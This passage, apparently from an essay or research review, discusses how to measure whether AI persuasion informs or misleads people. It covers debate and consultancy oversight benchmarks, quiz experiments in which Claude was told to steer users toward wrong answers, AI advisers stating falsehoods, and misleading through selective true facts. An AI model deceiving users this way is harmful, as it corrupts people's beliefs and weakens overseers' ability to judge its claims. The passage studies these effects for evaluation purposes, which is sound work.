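The formula also assumes that *T* and *F* would be the same if users chose the side themselves, but in these experiments the researchers chose it. Someone who asks for the case for her own view starts closer to the end of the scale, so she has less room to move. The experiments in which chatbots argued users' own side were about subjects such as gun control, where nobody can say which shifts count towards *T*.

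The *agent score difference*, introduced by Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, is close to truth discrimination. It compares the probability a judge gives the true answer when an AI argues for it with the probability the judge gives the false answer when an AI argues for that instead. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. They object to scoring methods such as debate by the judge's accuracy alone, because a judge who believes whatever a model freely chooses to say will be accurate as long as the model is usually right, but will have no defence when it lies.

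In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate scored highest. Consultancy, where the judge can question a single adviser, scored lower than having the judge answer alone. It also scored lower than showing the judge one argument without letting it ask questions, so questioning the adviser lowered the score, at least for this judge.

### What people would have believed without the AI

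A before-and-after shift includes any change that would have happened anyway. Suppose that thinking about a conspiracy theory for ten minutes lowers belief in it by 2 points. The unrestricted model would then have caused a fall of 10.1 points rather than 12.1, and a rise of 15.7 points rather than 13.7, because the 2-point fall offset part of the rise. Its persuasion would still be 12.9, because the two corrections cancel. But its truth discrimination would drop from −0.8 to −2.8, and the restricted model's from 3.2 to 1.2.

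A study with no unaided group can still give a fair estimate of persuasion. But epistemic uplift is measured against what people would have believed without the help, so its estimate of uplift may include the effect of people's own good judgment.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, included such a group. They had 888 people take a ten-question quiz, with two answer choices per question, covering trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who steered them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

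People who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. The table compares the others with them.

| Persuader | Accuracy when steered right | Accuracy when steered wrong | *T* | *F* | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 12.2 | 15.1 | 0.55 |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.50 |

Claude's persuasion was 13.7 points, compared with 7.8 for human advisers. Its truth discrimination was −1.5, which could easily be chance, and theirs was zero. Claude therefore had a larger effect on people's scores, for better or worse, but was no more likely to improve them. If it steers people right and wrong equally often, they average 68.8%, about what they would have scored alone.

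These numbers need some care because people who are already right 70.2% of the time can gain at most 29.8 points but can lose 70.2. As a share of the possible change, honest persuasion by Claude removed 41% of people's mistakes, while deception spoiled only 22% of their correct answers, so the truth did have an advantage by this measure. Raw points are the right measure of people's final accuracy, but the proportions are a better guide to how hard it is to change the mind of someone who is wrong or right.

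The share of quiz takers who followed Claude's false advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed its true advice did not fall significantly. Claude is now much more capable than the version tested, and later versions may be more convincing with both true and false advice.

Random assignment shows how the offer of a conversation affected people, but not which part of the conversation caused the effect, because people shape the conversations they have. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot but are unlikely to have the same exchange with it.

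### Confidence that matches accuracy

If every quiz taker had asked Claude for the best case for the answer they already favoured, most would have kept that answer, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy would hardly have changed, and the effect of the help would have shown up only in their confidence.

People are *calibrated* if the claims they consider 80% likely turn out to be true 80% of the time. Recchia and colleagues' experiment used the Brier score, which combines calibration with accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the probability a person gives that their answer is right and the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

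Imagine a user who answers ten questions, says she is 60% sure each time, and gets six right. Her score is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

She then reads ten one-sided cases for her own answers. She keeps them all but is now 90% sure of each, and her score worsens to

0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

If the reading had also helped her correct one mistake, so that she got seven right, she would still score 0.25, slightly worse than at the start. With the extra confidence, she would need eight right answers to improve on her starting score.

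The Brier score rewards honesty about one's own uncertainty. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) explains that someone who states a probability *r* when the true chance is *p* receives an expected penalty of (*r* − *p*)². For the user above, that is (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09, the amount by which her score got worse. When the paper adds a reward for winning approval, overstating one's confidence can become the better strategy. A chatbot that users rate, or a resident speaking to a council, is in a similar position.

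In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76% while accuracy slipped from 51% to 47%. Their scale treats zero as a coin toss, so those confidence figures correspond to probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.88. By a rough calculation, if everyone had stated the average, the Brier score would have worsened from 0.26 to 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%.

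Calibration alone is not enough, however. If half the claims on a list are true, a person who says 50% about every one is perfectly calibrated but has not distinguished the true claims from the false ones.

### What the usual measures miss

Researchers often ask people how strong or convincing they found an argument. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that such ratings may overstate how much a message persuades. The ratings also can't show whether a message informs, since participants in the conspiracy study rated the case for the theories higher than the case against them. The meta-analysis combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between language models and human persuaders. Most of its data are changes in attitude, support for policies or ratings of messages. The only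 quiz among the seven studies, from Liu and colleagues, is included as a compliance rate, which counts a move to either the right or the wrong answer as a success.

Win rates generally don't separate informing people from misleading them. In that quiz, people followed Claude 67.5% of the time and humans 59.9%, but Claude's figure combines 88.6% when it was steering them toward the right answer with 45.7% when it was steering them toward a wrong one. In court, as the lawsuits showed, a win rate can also stay flat because different people are suing.

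Satisfaction is an even less direct measure of accuracy. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a chatbot that helps voters compare parties were highly satisfied and mostly agreed that they understood politics better afterwards. People who already liked AI reported learning more, and daily chatbot users were more than twice as likely as people who rarely or never used one to report a larger gain. They may have learned more, or they may just think well of chatbots. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), another study of political conversations with AI, avoids this problem by measuring changes in knowledge and confidence separately.

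People sometimes follow an adviser they consider unreliable. Participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment rated an adviser that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them took its answer on the last question.

Checking each factual claim works well against an AI that lies. When the AI advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments argued for a false answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations, compared with 7% when they argued for a true one. They almost never misled people with true statements alone. But the advisers were allowed to lie, and the questions were about physics and probability, where it is hard to reach the wrong answer without a false step. On the conspiracy theories, where an advocate has many suggestive facts to use, GPT-4o could mislead people even when nearly every claim passed the check.

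### Questions with no known answer

Whether a town should ban short-term rentals depends partly on what its people value, so no answer sheet can give *T* and *F* for the resident's letter. Several partial tests are still possible.

The resident could estimate, before and after reading the letter, how many homes the town has lost to visitors, what enforcement would cost, and what happened to rents in towns that introduced a ban. She could also predict next year's rents, which could be scored once the year is over. Comparing her Brier scores from before and after would show whether she is better informed about things that bear on the decision, but not whether she weighs them sensibly. The choice of questions also matters, because a letter that misleads through selective use of true facts could improve her score on every fact that favours a ban. Somebody who hasn't seen the letter should write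 the questions, and should include some that the café owners would ask.

One test is to ask the assistant to argue for both conclusions. If it writes an equally good letter against the ban, the quality of the first letter is no reason to believe it. If the second letter is weak, the evidence may favour the first side, or the model may be biased towards it. The title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes this problem, and Jones and colleagues raise it about their own results. In their AI conversations, the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked neutrally, so an apparent advantage for truth could be an advantage for whatever the model already favours. Both letters can also omit the same awkward fact, as both preambles about truck brakes left out the scrapped trucks.

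One test is to change a key fact and run the request again. In that example, the sensors cost operators $90 million a year and, according to the case for repeal, have a benefit of $60 million. An official could change the cost to $45 million. If the request is an open question, the answer should change or at least become more hesitant. If the instruction is "justify repeal", Gemini will probably drop the comparison of costs and benefits and find another reason. That would show that the conclusion never depended on the figure, though the conclusion might still be correct. Even a draft that does change may change too much or too little, and the test covers only facts that somebody thought to change.

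An Ideological Turing Test could help check whether AI help has informed the user. In this test, people argue for a position they reject, and judges try to tell them apart from people who hold it. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025) uses it as an exercise to reduce hostility between opponents. Suppose AI helps a resident write a letter about a dispute with a café owner. If she can't write a paragraph that a café owner would accept as his own, the letter hasn't taught her much about the dispute. But the test is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a good mimic may have the facts wrong on both sides and someone who is right may be bad at imitation. The exercise can also change what it is meant to measure, since people who argue for a view partly persuade themselves of it.

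A fifth test measures how beliefs change across many people. Someone who weighs evidence properly can't predict which way the next piece will push her, because if she could, she would already have changed her mind. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this idea to the reasoning of language models by measuring how well a starting belief predicts the change that follows. Among residents, a positive score would mean that those who lean towards a ban tend to move further towards it, while those who lean against it tend to move further away. This would be evidence of entrenchment even if we didn't know whether bans work.

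But people can pass this test without learning anything. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* models a rule-guessing game in which examples that fit players' guesses leave their average belief in a rule unchanged, even as most players grow surer of their own guesses.
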